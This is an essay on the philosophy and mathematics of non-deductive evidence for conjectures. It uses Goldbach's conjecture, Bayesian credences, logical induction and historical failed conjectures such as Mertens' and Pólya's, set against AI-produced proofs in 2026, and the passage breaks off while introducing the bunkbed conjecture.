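# How much numerical and heuristic evidence should count in AI-assisted mathematics

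## What counts as evidence when there is no proof

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has proved or refuted. Goldbach's conjecture, from a letter Christian Goldbach wrote to Leonhard Euler in 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which are whole numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves. For example, 8 is 3 + 5, and 20 is both 3 + 17 and 7 + 13. Computers have tested every even number up to about 4 × 10¹⁸, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*. A single even number that is not the sum of two primes would be a counterexample and would refute the conjecture. Testing numbers one at a time cannot prove it, because infinitely many would always remain untested.

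Mathematicians believe Goldbach's conjecture without a proof. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood wrote in 1922 that "there is no reasonable doubt that the theorem is correct", and philosophers still argue over whether the cases checked so far justify that confidence. Mathematicians place similar trust in many other unproved statements, for varying reasons. The strength of those reasons became a practical question in 2026, when AI systems began to produce numerical evidence, proofs and partial proofs faster than people could read them. The systems also settled enough old conjectures to test the earlier beliefs.

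### Informal and machine-checked proofs

An informal proof is a proof in ordinary mathematical language, which people check by reading. For example, we can prove that when two primes add up to an even number above 4, both are odd. If one of them were 2, the other would be an even number above 2, and no such number is prime. This one-sentence argument covers infinitely many cases, which testing cannot do.

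It also has a gap, because it doesn't explain why an even number above 2 is never prime (2 divides it). Almost all published proofs have gaps, and most of those gaps are far larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the work of the philosopher Don Fallis, who points out that authors do not always verify every step themselves, and that mathematicians sometimes accept a proof containing a step that nobody has verified. A proof sketch is an outline that deliberately leaves steps unjustified for someone to fill in.

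In principle, a doubter can demand that a proof's author spell out any step until only the axioms and the rules of logic are left, and this lets mathematicians agree. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, recall that in 2011 Edward Nelson claimed to have shown that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other. Even a claim this heretical was settled quickly, because others pointed out a subtle flaw and Nelson withdrew it. Day-to-day checking is looser. Klowden and Tao describe errors in the literature as common, and report that readers often accept an argument with little scrutiny if its conclusion seems plausible, but treat a surprising one with heavy suspicion. So mathematicians' prior beliefs about a statement already affect how hard they check its proof.

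A machine-checked proof removes the human reader from that part of the work. Its author writes the statement and every step in a formal language, and a program verifies each step. The language behind most of the recent results is Lean, which dates from 2013. It comes with a small core program, the kernel, that does the checking, and with a shared library of formalized mathematics called Mathlib. In Lean, Goldbach's conjecture might look like this:

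```
def Goldbach : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n = p + q
```

These lines state only the conjecture that for every even natural number n greater than 2, there are primes p and q with n = p + q. A proof would be a separate piece of code, which the kernel would accept or reject.

A person still has to check the formal statement. If a formal version of Goldbach's conjecture omits the condition that q is prime, it becomes trivial, because p = 2 and q = n − 2 always work. Lean would accept a proof of a line or two, and a careless reader could mistake the file for a proof of the conjecture. Such a mismatch between the formal statement and what the mathematician meant is called a misformalization. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that is false rather than trivial, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but fails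 because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Until recently, few mathematicians wrote formal proofs. Klowden and Tao estimated in March 2026 that turning an informal proof into a formal one takes five to ten times as much work as writing the informal proof. Doing so can uncover mistakes. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues translated the proof of that theorem, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills thousands of journal pages, and they found a problem in one published argument and had to use a different one.

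### The received view, and how mathematicians spend their time

Philosophers have traditionally held that only proof establishes a mathematical claim. Descartes required that a proposition follow from known principles by steps that the mind sees clearly, one after another. Gottlob Frege wrote in 1884 that "it is in the nature of mathematics always to prefer proof" to confirmation by examples. Defenders of this view can grant that mathematicians guess, experiment and draw analogies, but they regard all of that as discovery and hold that justification begins with the derivation.

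The reply is fair, but mathematicians have to act before the derivation exists. James Franklin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says they must decide which conjectures deserve investigation, which might yield to methods they already know, and which will probably remain unsolved until after the next tenure review. Someone who spends five years trying to prove a false statement has lost most of those years, so choosing a problem involves judging whether the statement is likely to be true.

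Evidence that a statement is true is different from evidence that someone can prove it soon. Goldbach's conjecture has long had plenty of evidence in its favor, but little to suggest that a proof is near. In 2000 the publisher Faber and Faber offered a million dollars for a proof within two years, confident that it probably wouldn't have to pay. It doubted that anyone was close to a proof, which didn't require doubting the conjecture itself. The number theorist Alan Baker said the same year that no big idea was on the horizon.

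Mathematicians also build on unproved statements. In 2018 someone proposed a weaker relative of Goldbach's conjecture on the forum MathOverflow: every even number above 2 is a sum of two positive integers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Goldbach's conjecture implies this statement because a prime has one prime factor, but the statement also allows numbers such as 8, which is 2 × 2 × 2. In 2024 Alexander Mangerel proved it for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which was itself unproved at the time. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved the whole statement without that assumption, though Goldbach's own conjecture was still open. The proof passed verification in Lean, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in its article on the result, *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026).

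### Four kinds of evidence for a conjecture

The most obvious evidence is checked cases, instances that someone has computed and found to hold. Inferring the general statement from them is called enumerative induction. A heuristic argument predicts a mathematical fact from unproved assumptions, typically that certain quantities behave as if they were random and independent. For instance, if the primes were scattered at random, a large even number would have so many chances to be the sum of two primes that failure would be very unlikely. Analogy draws on a similar statement already proved in a related setting. The last kind of evidence is long survival, when able people have looked for a counterexample, perhaps for centuries, without finding one.

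These kinds of evidence overlap, so it is easy to count the same evidence twice. The search up to 4 × 10¹⁸ supplies checked cases for Goldbach's conjecture, and it is also a large part of what people mean when they say that the conjecture has survived. How much survival supports a conjecture depends on how hard people have tried to refute it, and those attempts usually go unrecorded.

### What an AI system may deliver

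An AI system may produce a numerical pattern. One example concerns the Hadamard conjecture, that for every size divisible by 4 there is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows are perpendicular. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge and two colleagues, with help from Anthropic's model Claude, announced tables for all twelve sizes below 2,000 that were still missing one, as Liu (2026) recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Checking a table takes only multiplication and addition, so nobody has to trust the model about these twelve. A believer in the conjecture still has to trust that the untried sizes are like the ones people have tried. When a pattern is harder to recompute, the reader also has to trust the program that found it, and trust that whoever reported it did not leave out cases that did not fit.

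The system may instead deliver an informal proof or a sketch. The reader then has to trust every step, every earlier theorem it cites and, in a sketch, that the gaps can be filled. When the author is human, experienced readers get some help from what Klowden and Tao call the smell of an argument. People who lack good intuition tend to make superficial mistakes as well as deep ones, so the superficial mistakes warn of deeper ones. A language model learns to produce text that looks like a correct proof, so this warning is often absent even when the error is gross. Some of these proofs have no qualified reader. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website collecting Paul Erdős's problems, describes papers of 100 to 200 pages that people post after an AI has written and checked them: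 "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it." Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, adds that some of the people who submit proofs to such sites say they are not qualified to judge them.

Tao observes that readers of a machine-checked proof need not rely on the author's reputation or diligence. They still have to trust that the formal statement is the intended one, that someone actually ran the check, and that the checking software is sound. Checking a proof is also different from understanding it. When a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, nobody yet understood its many steps, and the mathematician Maksym Radziwill objected in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that it did nothing to answer the question "why?".

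Real releases mix the three. OpenAI posted 722 papers in October, and by Xena's count about 45% came with some Lean code. For the rest, readers had an informal proof and the company's caution that "some of the unformalized results could have issues," quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release.

### May to December 2026

On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture. In July, by the chronology in Liu's notes, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used Claude to refute the Jacobian conjecture in three and more dimensions, with an explicit polynomial map that has a constant Jacobian determinant but sends different points to the same place. On 1 August OpenAI released ten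 results from its model Astra, all with Lean proofs, and on 23 August Alpöge posted a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, answering a question from 1947. In September Anthropic published a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines that its agents wrote in eleven days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and within a day it withdrew three for errors, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The machine-checked classification of finite simple groups followed later that month. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*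 (2026). Also on 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time, which nobody had checked independently when Liu wrote. On 2 December Anthropic released a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, a bounded operator on Hilbert space that maps no closed subspace into itself except zero and the whole space. Three independent proof checkers accepted it in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026).

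### Credence, calibration and base rate

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims to which they give a credence of 0.8 turn out to be true, and likewise for other credences. Suppose a perfectly calibrated mathematician gives each of ten unrelated conjectures a credence of 0.9. The chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one is false. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture therefore does not show by itself that its believers were overconfident. Showing that would require comparing credences with outcomes across many conjectures.

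The base rate is the share of correct items in the class a claim comes from, and it matters even after someone has checked the claim. A referee might pass 95% of correct proofs and, by oversight, 20% of wrong ones. If 700 of every 1,000 submitted proofs are correct, the referee passes 665 of those and 60 of the others, so a proof that passes has a 92% chance of being correct. If only 100 of the 1,000 are correct, the referee passes 95 correct proofs and 180 wrong ones, and the chance falls to 35%.

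The numbers in that example are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Tao complains that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made. According to Liu, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from about 4,000 attempted problems. A better-controlled figure comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians pose research problems whose solutions they know and have never put online. In its second round, experts graded four AI systems' answers to ten problems, and seven of the problems received at least one passing answer. That is a rate per problem, but a reader with a single AI-written proof needs the rate per answer, which could be much lower.

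## Why checked cases can support a general claim

Frege preferred proof because he doubted that examples could teach us much about numbers. He wrote in 1884 that scientists who generalize from experiments rely on every place and moment being as good as any other under the same conditions. He thought numbers were different: "Position in the number series is not a matter of indifference" (translation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He borrowed his examples from Leibniz: 3 and 6 are triangular numbers, 4 and 9 are squares, and 8 is a cube. Knowing that 9 is a square gives us no reason to expect that 10 is also a square.

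But numbers also have a lot in common, and only some of their properties vary with position. The first million digits of π pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, and someone who had seen only those would reasonably expect the second million to pass too, even without a proof. James Franklin uses this example to argue that induction doesn't depend on nature being uniform. The digits of π would be the same under any laws of physics, yet expecting the next million to pass seems as sensible as expecting the next flame to be hot.

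Kurt Gödel took a similar view in 1951. If mathematics describes an objective world, he said, "there is no reason why inductive methods should not be applied in mathematics". Brown (2020), in *Legitimate Mathematical Methods*, supports Gödel's conclusion by imagining that a truthful, all-knowing goddess certifies the principles of quantum mechanics and then leaves. Physicists would derive what they could from those principles and keep experimenting to learn the rest. Mathematicians are in much the same position with the axioms of arithmetic, so Brown thinks they should also use inductive evidence for what they cannot derive. This makes induction legitimate in principle. But samples can be unrepresentative even in physics, and mathematicians who check cases may be unable to obtain a representative one.

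### A sample of small numbers

The philosopher Alan Baker (not the number theorist of the same name) turned this worry into an argument in *Is There a Problem of Induction for Mathematics?* (2007). He calls a number "minute" if people can write it down in ordinary decimal notation, allowing exponents but not exponents of exponents. Every number that anyone will ever test is minute, while infinitely many numbers are not. Size also affects the properties of numbers. Primes and squares, for example, become rarer as numbers get larger. Any sample of checked cases is therefore biased toward small numbers, and Baker concluded that checked cases alone should not increase anyone's confidence in a general statement about numbers. He also thought that mathematicians generally give them no weight.

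Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, imagines two people. One knows nothing about Goldbach's conjecture except that it holds up to 4 × 10¹⁸. The other knows hardly any trigonometry but has tested the identity sin²θ + cos²θ = 1 on 4 × 10¹⁸ angles drawn at random from the full circle. Paseau expects most mathematically minded readers to find the identity better supported, because the angles cover the whole range. For example, if the identity failed for 1% of angles, 1,000 random trials would miss every failure only about once in 23,000 attempts. We can't make the same calculation for the natural numbers, because there is no way to draw one at random from the whole infinite set with equal chances.

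Some of Baker's critics replied that scientific samples are biased in a similar way. Every observed raven lived close to us in space and time, yet biologists still generalize about ravens. Baker answered that closeness to us depends on who is observing, whereas smallness is a property of the number itself. We also have prior reason to think that a number's size affects its other properties, but none to think that a raven's distance from human beings affects the raven.

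Baker gave up his conclusion for another reason in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024), where he still holds that the sample is biased but argues that the bias usually strengthens the evidence. Suppose someone tests a claimed limit on human strength by measuring 1,000 professional athletes, and none of them exceeds it. The athletes are unrepresentative, but they test the claim harder than 1,000 random people would. Baker thinks the numbers up to 1,000 are like the athletes. They include examples of nearly every property that number theorists care about, while a run of 1,000 much larger numbers may contain no prime and no square. General statements also tend to fail at the smallest number of some kind, which is why Goldbach's conjecture has to exclude 2. Rare combinations of properties turn up early too, as with 0, 1 and 144, the only numbers that are both squares and Fibonacci numbers.

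This defense works best for statements that, if false, would fail because of some individual number's unusual properties, and less well for statements about running totals. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n greater than 1, at least half of the numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. He had checked this up to 1,500. The conjecture is false, but whether it fails at n depends on the balance among all the numbers up to n, so a small number with unusual properties would not have exposed the error.

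Baker's earlier argument also had a problem with one of its examples, a pattern that might hold for every minute number and then fail. A 2010 result showed that the pattern first fails no later than a little over 10³¹⁶, which can be written down and so counts as minute.

### The evidence for Goldbach's conjecture

Euler had checked Goldbach's conjecture up to about 1,000 by 1742. The current bound in the literature, 4 × 10¹⁸, dates from April 2012, when a group led by Tomás Oliveira e Silva completed a computation that used about 780 years of processor time. According to his web page *Goldbach conjecture verification*, the group repeated only about a seventh of the work as a check, including everything up to 4 × 10¹⁷.

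For each even number, the program found the smallest prime that can be subtracted from it to leave another prime. The largest such prime was 9,781, for 3,325,581,707,333,960,528. Only about 1,200 primes are that small, so the program never came close to exhausting the candidates for any even number in the range.

Such margins are more informative than a list of passes. The number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes fluctuates but tends to grow, from one for 8 to at least 500 for every even number around 100,000. Georg Cantor published a table of these counts up to 1,000 in 1894, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that mathematicians became much more confident in Goldbach's conjecture at about that time. If the counts persuaded them, Baker was partly right in 2007, because the trend in the cases influenced them more than the number of cases that had passed.

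The trend also reverses the worry about size. Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive Justification in Mathematics*, points out that if the counts grow, the smallest even numbers are the most likely to fail, and those have already passed. He admits that the trend is itself extrapolated from checked cases, but thinks only someone who rejects enumerative induction altogether can object to that. A heuristic argument from the density of the primes predicts the same growth.

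Other conjectures lack this advantage. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does, and mathematicians have conjectured that every perfect number is even. Ochem and Rao proved in 2012 that any odd perfect number must be larger than 10¹⁵⁰⁰. Testing numbers up to 10¹⁸ would therefore provide no new evidence about the conjecture.

The rest of the evidence is mostly theorems close to Goldbach's conjecture. In the 1930s Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes, and in 2013 Harald Helfgott proved the same for every odd number from 7 upward. Mathematicians have also proved that every even number is a sum of at most six primes, and that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number that is either prime or a product of two primes.

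Number theorists have also proved that any counterexamples have density zero, meaning that the share of even numbers up to N that violate the conjecture shrinks toward 0 as N grows. This result does not rule out a single counterexample, or even infinitely many thinly spread ones.

Hardy and Littlewood proposed a formula that estimates how many ways a large number can be written as a sum of a given number of primes. Mathematicians have proved it for three or more primes. If it also holds for two, Goldbach's conjecture is true for all sufficiently large even numbers.

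Paseau adds that mathematicians also take account of what their colleagues believe. This is reasonable, but most of those colleagues rely on the same computation and theorems, so their agreement adds less evidence than the same number of independent opinions would.

### Where a counterexample would be

Bayes' rule says how much a finding E should change someone's credence in a hypothesis H:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

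Here P(H) is the credence before the finding, P(H | E) is the credence after it, and P(E | H) is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true. Let H be Goldbach's conjecture, and let E be the finding that it holds for every even number above 2 with at most 18 digits. The actual search went slightly further, into the 19-digit numbers. If the conjecture is true, the check must succeed, so P(E | H) = 1. We also need the probability that the check would succeed if the conjecture were false, which depends on how large the smallest counterexample would be.

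Suppose someone starts with a credence of 50% in the conjecture and thinks that, if it is false, the least counterexample is equally likely to have any number of digits from 1 to 300. The check covers 18 of those 300 possibilities, so a false conjecture would survive it with probability 282/300, or 0.94. Her new credence is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.94), or about 51.5%, so half a billion billion successful cases have raised it by about 1.5 percentage points.

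Now suppose instead that she checks exactly the same cases but puts 90% of that probability on counterexamples of at most 18 digits. A false conjecture would then pass the check with probability only 0.1, so her credence rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%. The table gives the result for four assumptions and two starting credences.

| Probability that the least counterexample, if any, has at most 18 digits | Credence after the check, starting from 50% | Credence after the check, starting from 90% |
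|---|---|---|
| 6% (equal chances for 1 to 300 digits) | 51.5% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 94.7% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 98.9% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

The number of cases checked matters much less than where we assume the smallest counterexample would be if the conjecture were false. If it were equally likely to have any number of digits from 1 to 300, extending the check from 17 digits to 18 would take ten times as many cases and add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the probability that the conjecture is true. Someone who assumed a 90% chance that the counterexample would be below 1,000 would have reached a probability of 91% from Euler's check alone.

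For Goldbach's conjecture, the growing counts give a good reason to expect any counterexample to appear early. Without such a reason, the choice of row in the table is close to a guess. Corfield (2001), in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, reports a common complaint about Bayesian accounts of science, that everything depends on the starting credences and nobody can say how an expert should choose them. He thinks the complaint is partly right, and the table supports that view.

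Paseau shows that the early cases must eventually provide most of the support. The argument assumes only that each new case adds some support and that total support is a number that can't exceed 1. The total therefore has to level off, so for any amount of support, however small, there is a point beyond which all further cases together add less than that amount. This means larger cases can't always be better evidence than smaller ones.

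Paseau's argument doesn't establish where the leveling off happens. If the smallest counterexample were equally likely to have any number of digits from 1 to 300, checks would keep adding support until they reached 300-digit numbers, far beyond what any computer can check. Someone who merely distrusts small numbers, as one might distrust a vaccine tested only on children under ten, can therefore accept the argument and still say that nobody has checked far enough.

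Paseau also multiplies credences case by case. The credence in a general statement is the credence in its first case, times the credence in the second given the first, and so on forever. If someone stays 99% sure of each next case, however many have passed, the product is 0, and no amount of checking can raise it. To have any credence in the general statement, one must quickly become nearly certain of later cases. Paseau gives a sequence of credences whose product is about 71%, but five successful cases then raise it to 99.9%, which is far too fast for most conjectures. The model doesn't prevent overconfidence, so its user has to supply realistic credences.

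### Pólya's patterns

In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954) Pólya treated checked cases as one instance of a wider pattern. A conjecture A implies a statement B, B turns out to be true, and A becomes more credible. As a deduction this would be a fallacy, but as a claim about support it follows from Bayes' rule. When A implies B, P(B | A) = 1, and the rule reduces to

P(A | B) = P(A) / P(B).

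Confirming a consequence therefore supports a conjecture only to the extent that the consequence was in doubt. Suppose the credence in a conjecture A is 50%, and A implies B. If B already had a credence of 99%, learning that B is true raises the credence in A to 50.5%. If B had a credence of 60%, the credence in A rises to 83%. The same calculation applies to checking cases. If the conjecture is false and its smallest counterexample is equally likely to have any number of digits from 1 to 300, the check to 18 digits had a 97% chance of succeeding overall. Its success raises the credence in the conjecture to 0.5 / 0.97, which is again 51.5%.

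Paseau adds that the support is greater when the proved consequences are numerous, varied and independent, and when they come close to the conjecture. By these standards, the theorems around Goldbach's conjecture support it less than their difficulty suggests. The six-prime theorem is much weaker than the conjecture, which allows only two primes. Helfgott's theorem is closer, but Vinogradov had already proved it for all sufficiently large odd numbers, and probably few number theorists doubted the remaining cases.

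The same applies to the weaker statement that GPT-6 Astra proved in September 2026, which follows from Goldbach's conjecture. Someone who was 95% sure of the conjecture and 99% sure of the weaker statement before the proof should now be about 96% sure of the conjecture. If AI systems prove a hundred more consequences that everyone already believed, those proofs will add less support than one might expect from their number.

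Another of Pólya's patterns is that confidence in a conjecture should fall when a possible ground for it turns out to be false. Suppose the search had found an even number near 10¹⁸ that could be written as a sum of two primes in only three ways. That number would satisfy Goldbach's conjecture and count as another success, but it would also contradict the belief that the number of ways keeps growing, so the conjecture would look less secure. A report that gives only the number of successes would hide this, so anyone who runs a large search should also publish the cases that came closest to failing.

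### Logical omniscience

All of these calculations break a rule of standard probability theory, which says that anything that follows from statements with probability 1 also has probability 1. Someone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved yet. If Goldbach's conjecture follows from the axioms, its probability was already 1 in 1742, and starting from 50% was a mistake.

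Single cases raise the same difficulty. A finite calculation would settle whether 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ is a sum of two primes, but no computer could carry it out. Paseau observes that mathematicians have no opinion on the question, yet standard probability theory allows them to give the claim only a probability of 0 or 1. Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience.

All mathematicians may fall short of perfect rationality, but saying so doesn't help them decide which of two unproved statements deserves more confidence. Paseau points out that people weighed evidence sensibly long before anyone had axioms for probability, and that people can place sensible bets on unsettled arithmetic today. Several philosophers have tried to loosen the theory to allow for uncertainty about unproved statements. Garber (1983) proposed treating "A entails B" as a basic statement that a person can be unsure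 of, so that finding a proof counts as learning something new. Skipper and Bjerring (2020) limit the reasoner to a fixed number of inference steps. Paseau calls all such models controversial.

Franklin holds that evidence objectively supports a conclusion to some degree, much as premises either entail a conclusion or don't. This degree of support is a logical probability, and Franklin does not require that anyone be able to compute it. He explains that evidence can partially support a mathematical claim that may also be provable, because several logical relations can hold between the same statements at once and people may know only some of them. Before anyone had proved that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, measurements of many such triangles supported the claim. The later proof added another logical relation without cancelling the first.

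On this view, the checked cases and the growing counts support Goldbach's conjecture whether or not the axioms entail it. Franklin's account fits the way mathematicians reason, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty that, if the axioms entail the conjecture, the usual rules of probability set its probability given the axioms at 1.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, replaces omniscience with a standard that a computer program can meet. It starts from a traditional argument for the rules of probability, which is that someone whose credences break the rules will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But if she gives 50% to a theorem whose proof nobody knows, an opponent can be sure of winning only by finding the proof, which may take longer than the age of the universe. The new standard requires only that no opponent with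 realistic computing power can win an unlimited amount.

The setting is a market in mathematical statements, where a share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A program lists the theorems of some set of axioms one by one. Each day the reasoner posts prices between 0 and 1 for shares in various statements, and each price is her credence in that statement.

The traders are also programs. Each day, every trader decides what to buy and sell, in time polynomial in the number of days, and its trades must vary continuously with the prices. Its holdings can be valued in any way consistent with the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these values stay above some fixed floor but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

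The main theorem is that a program can compute such prices. The program merges all the possible traders into one, giving each a limited budget. Each day it looks for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most a negligible amount. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

This one condition implies that the price of every statement converges and that the limiting prices obey the ordinary rules of probability. The price of a theorem converges to 1, the price of a refuted statement converges to 0, and the price of a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute converges to a value strictly between them. The condition also implies that if a fast program can list an endless series of provable statements, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even when its proof is far too long to find by then.

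Goldbach's conjecture shows how this treats the next case differently from the general claim. If the conjecture is true, each of its cases is provable, so the reasoner's probability for the nth case on day n approaches 1. Its probability for the whole conjecture goes to 1 if the axioms prove the conjecture and to 0 if a counterexample exists. If the conjecture is true but unprovable from those axioms, that probability settles somewhere in between, so the reasoner becomes almost certain of each new case but always keeps some doubt about the conjecture.

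None of this yields a number that a mathematician could use today, because the guarantees hold only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. A program could price Goldbach's conjecture at either 0.01 or 0.99 for the first billion days and still satisfy the criterion. No general method can determine how long to wait before the prices are close to their limits. Such a method would give a program for telling provable statements from refutable ones, and logicians have proved that no program can do that for every statement of arithmetic.

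## Conjectures backed by computation, and where computation misled

How strongly checked cases support a conjecture depends on how large its smallest counterexample would be if it were false. Mathematicians now know roughly where the counterexamples to several famous false conjectures lie and why earlier computations missed them. In some cases, the data from those computations already gave reason to doubt the conjecture.

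### Counting primes

Gauss and Legendre worked from long tables of primes in the late eighteenth century, as He, Lee and colleagues recount in *Murmurations* (2026), when they proposed estimates for π(x), the number of primes up to x. Gauss's estimate is the logarithmic integral,

li(x) = ∫₀ˣ dt / ln t,

which treats a number near t as having a 1 in ln t chance of being prime. It is very accurate, and in every table it is also slightly too high.

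| x | Primes up to x | Excess of li(x) over the true count | Excess in units of √x / ln x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 168 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 10⁶ | 78,498 | 130 | 1.8 |
| 10⁹ | 50,847,534 | 1,701 | 1.1 |
| 10¹² | 37,607,912,018 | 38,263 | 1.06 |
| 10¹⁸ | 24,739,954,287,740,860 | 21,949,555 | 0.91 |

The estimate's excess over the actual count of primes grows from 10 to almost 22 million, much like the growing margin that supports Goldbach's conjecture. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the count nevertheless eventually exceeds the estimate, and that the difference between them then changes sign infinitely often.

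His proof did not show where this first happens. In 1933 his student Stanley Skewes showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that it happens before 10 to the power 10 to the power 10³⁴. Carter Bays and Richard Hudson found in 2000 that it happens near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. No earlier case is known, though one may exist. Jan Büthe later proved that there is none below 10¹⁹.

Riemann's formula for π(x) explains both the pattern and its failure. It starts from li(x), subtracts roughly √x / ln x, and adds infinitely many waves, one for each pair of zeros of his zeta function. The last column of the table measures the excess in units of √x / ln x. It stays near 1, and the pattern fails when the waves push it below 0. The tallest wave has a height of 0.14 in this unit, and the next two have heights of about 0.10 and 0.08. Even if the tallest waves all peaked at the same x, it would take 21 of them to cancel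 the 1. Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak estimated in 1994, from plausible assumptions about the zeros, that π(x) exceeds li(x) on only about 0.000026% of the number line, measured on a logarithmic scale.

A similar pattern fails much sooner. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes with remainder 3 when divided by 4 seem to outnumber those with remainder 1. He and colleagues list the primes up to 100, and remainder 1 never leads in that range. It first leads at 26,861, and next at 616,841. The bias is the same size as before in the natural unit, but the tallest wave is more than twice as high, at about 0.33, so the waves overcome the bias more often. Counting successes in a table up to 20,000 could not have distinguished the two patterns.

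Littlewood also showed that the waves' total, measured in the natural unit, reaches at least a constant multiple of ln ln ln x for arbitrarily large x. This triple logarithm goes to infinity, but it is only about 1.3 at 10¹⁸ and 1.9 at 10³¹⁶. It is practically constant in any table a computer could produce, so the total looks bounded there even though it eventually exceeds any limit.

A growing margin is therefore reassuring only if it outgrows the fluctuations around it, as the counts behind Goldbach's conjecture appear to do.

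### Pólya and Mertens

Pólya's conjecture about prime factors has the same weakness. It concerns a running total that rises by 1 for each number with an even number of prime factors and falls by 1 for each of the others. The conjecture is equivalent to the claim that this total is never above 0 after the first step. The total up to n tends to lie about 0.68√n below 0, but it oscillates around that level by similar amounts.

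C. B. Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture is false and estimated that it fails near 10³⁶¹. His estimate was a poor guide to the first failure. Two years later R. Sherman Lehman found a counterexample at 906,180,359, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the smallest is 906,150,257. From there until about 906,488,000 the total is mostly positive, but it peaks at only 829, less than 3% of the square root of n. A test of 1,000 random numbers below a billion would have had about a 29% chance of including at least one from that stretch.

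The Mertens conjecture concerns a similar total M(n), which leaves out every number divisible by a square larger than 1. Franz Mertens tabulated M(n) up to 10,000 and conjectured in 1897 that it lies strictly between −√n and √n for n above 1. Robert von Sterneck extended the tables and proposed a bound half as large for n above 200. That stronger conjecture first fails at 7,725,038,629, where M(n) is 43,947 and half of √n is just over 43,946.

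By 1985 computers had checked Mertens' own bound for nearly eight billion values of n without finding a failure. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele then proved in *Disproof of the Mertens conjecture* that M(n)/√n exceeds 1.06 for some n and falls below −1.009 for others. They did not compute M(n) for any such n. They knew the frequencies of the waves to about 100 decimal places, which let them use a method for finding short vectors in a lattice to find a point where 70 of the largest waves nearly coincide. They then bounded the effect of the rest.

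Their proof does not give a specific counterexample. Tadej Kotnik and te Riele showed in 2006 that one exists below e to the power 1.59 × 10⁴⁰, and Seungki Kim and Phong Nguyen later lowered the exponent to about 1.96 × 10¹⁹. The new bound has more than eight billion billion digits, but it is far below the first counterexample that Kotnik and Jan van de Lune had predicted by extrapolating from computed values.

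The result didn't surprise many number theorists. A. E. Ingham had shown in 1942 that the conjecture would force exact arithmetical relations among the heights of the zeros, and nobody had reason to expect them. Specialists rightly gave this argument more weight than the billions of successful cases, because all the checked cases were in a range where the evidence would look almost the same whether the conjecture was true or false.

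### A graph with 7,222 points

For the bunkbed conjecture, the trouble was that a counterexample seemed to need a large network. The conjecture concerns a network of points and lines with an identical copy above it, where vertical posts join some of the points to their copies. Each line in the original and the copy is deleted if its own coin flip lands tails, while the posts stay. Pieter Kasteleyn conjectured in the 1980s that a point on the lower level is always at least as likely to remain connected to another lower point as to that other point's copy on the upper level. The claim looks obvious because reaching the upper level seems to require an extra step.

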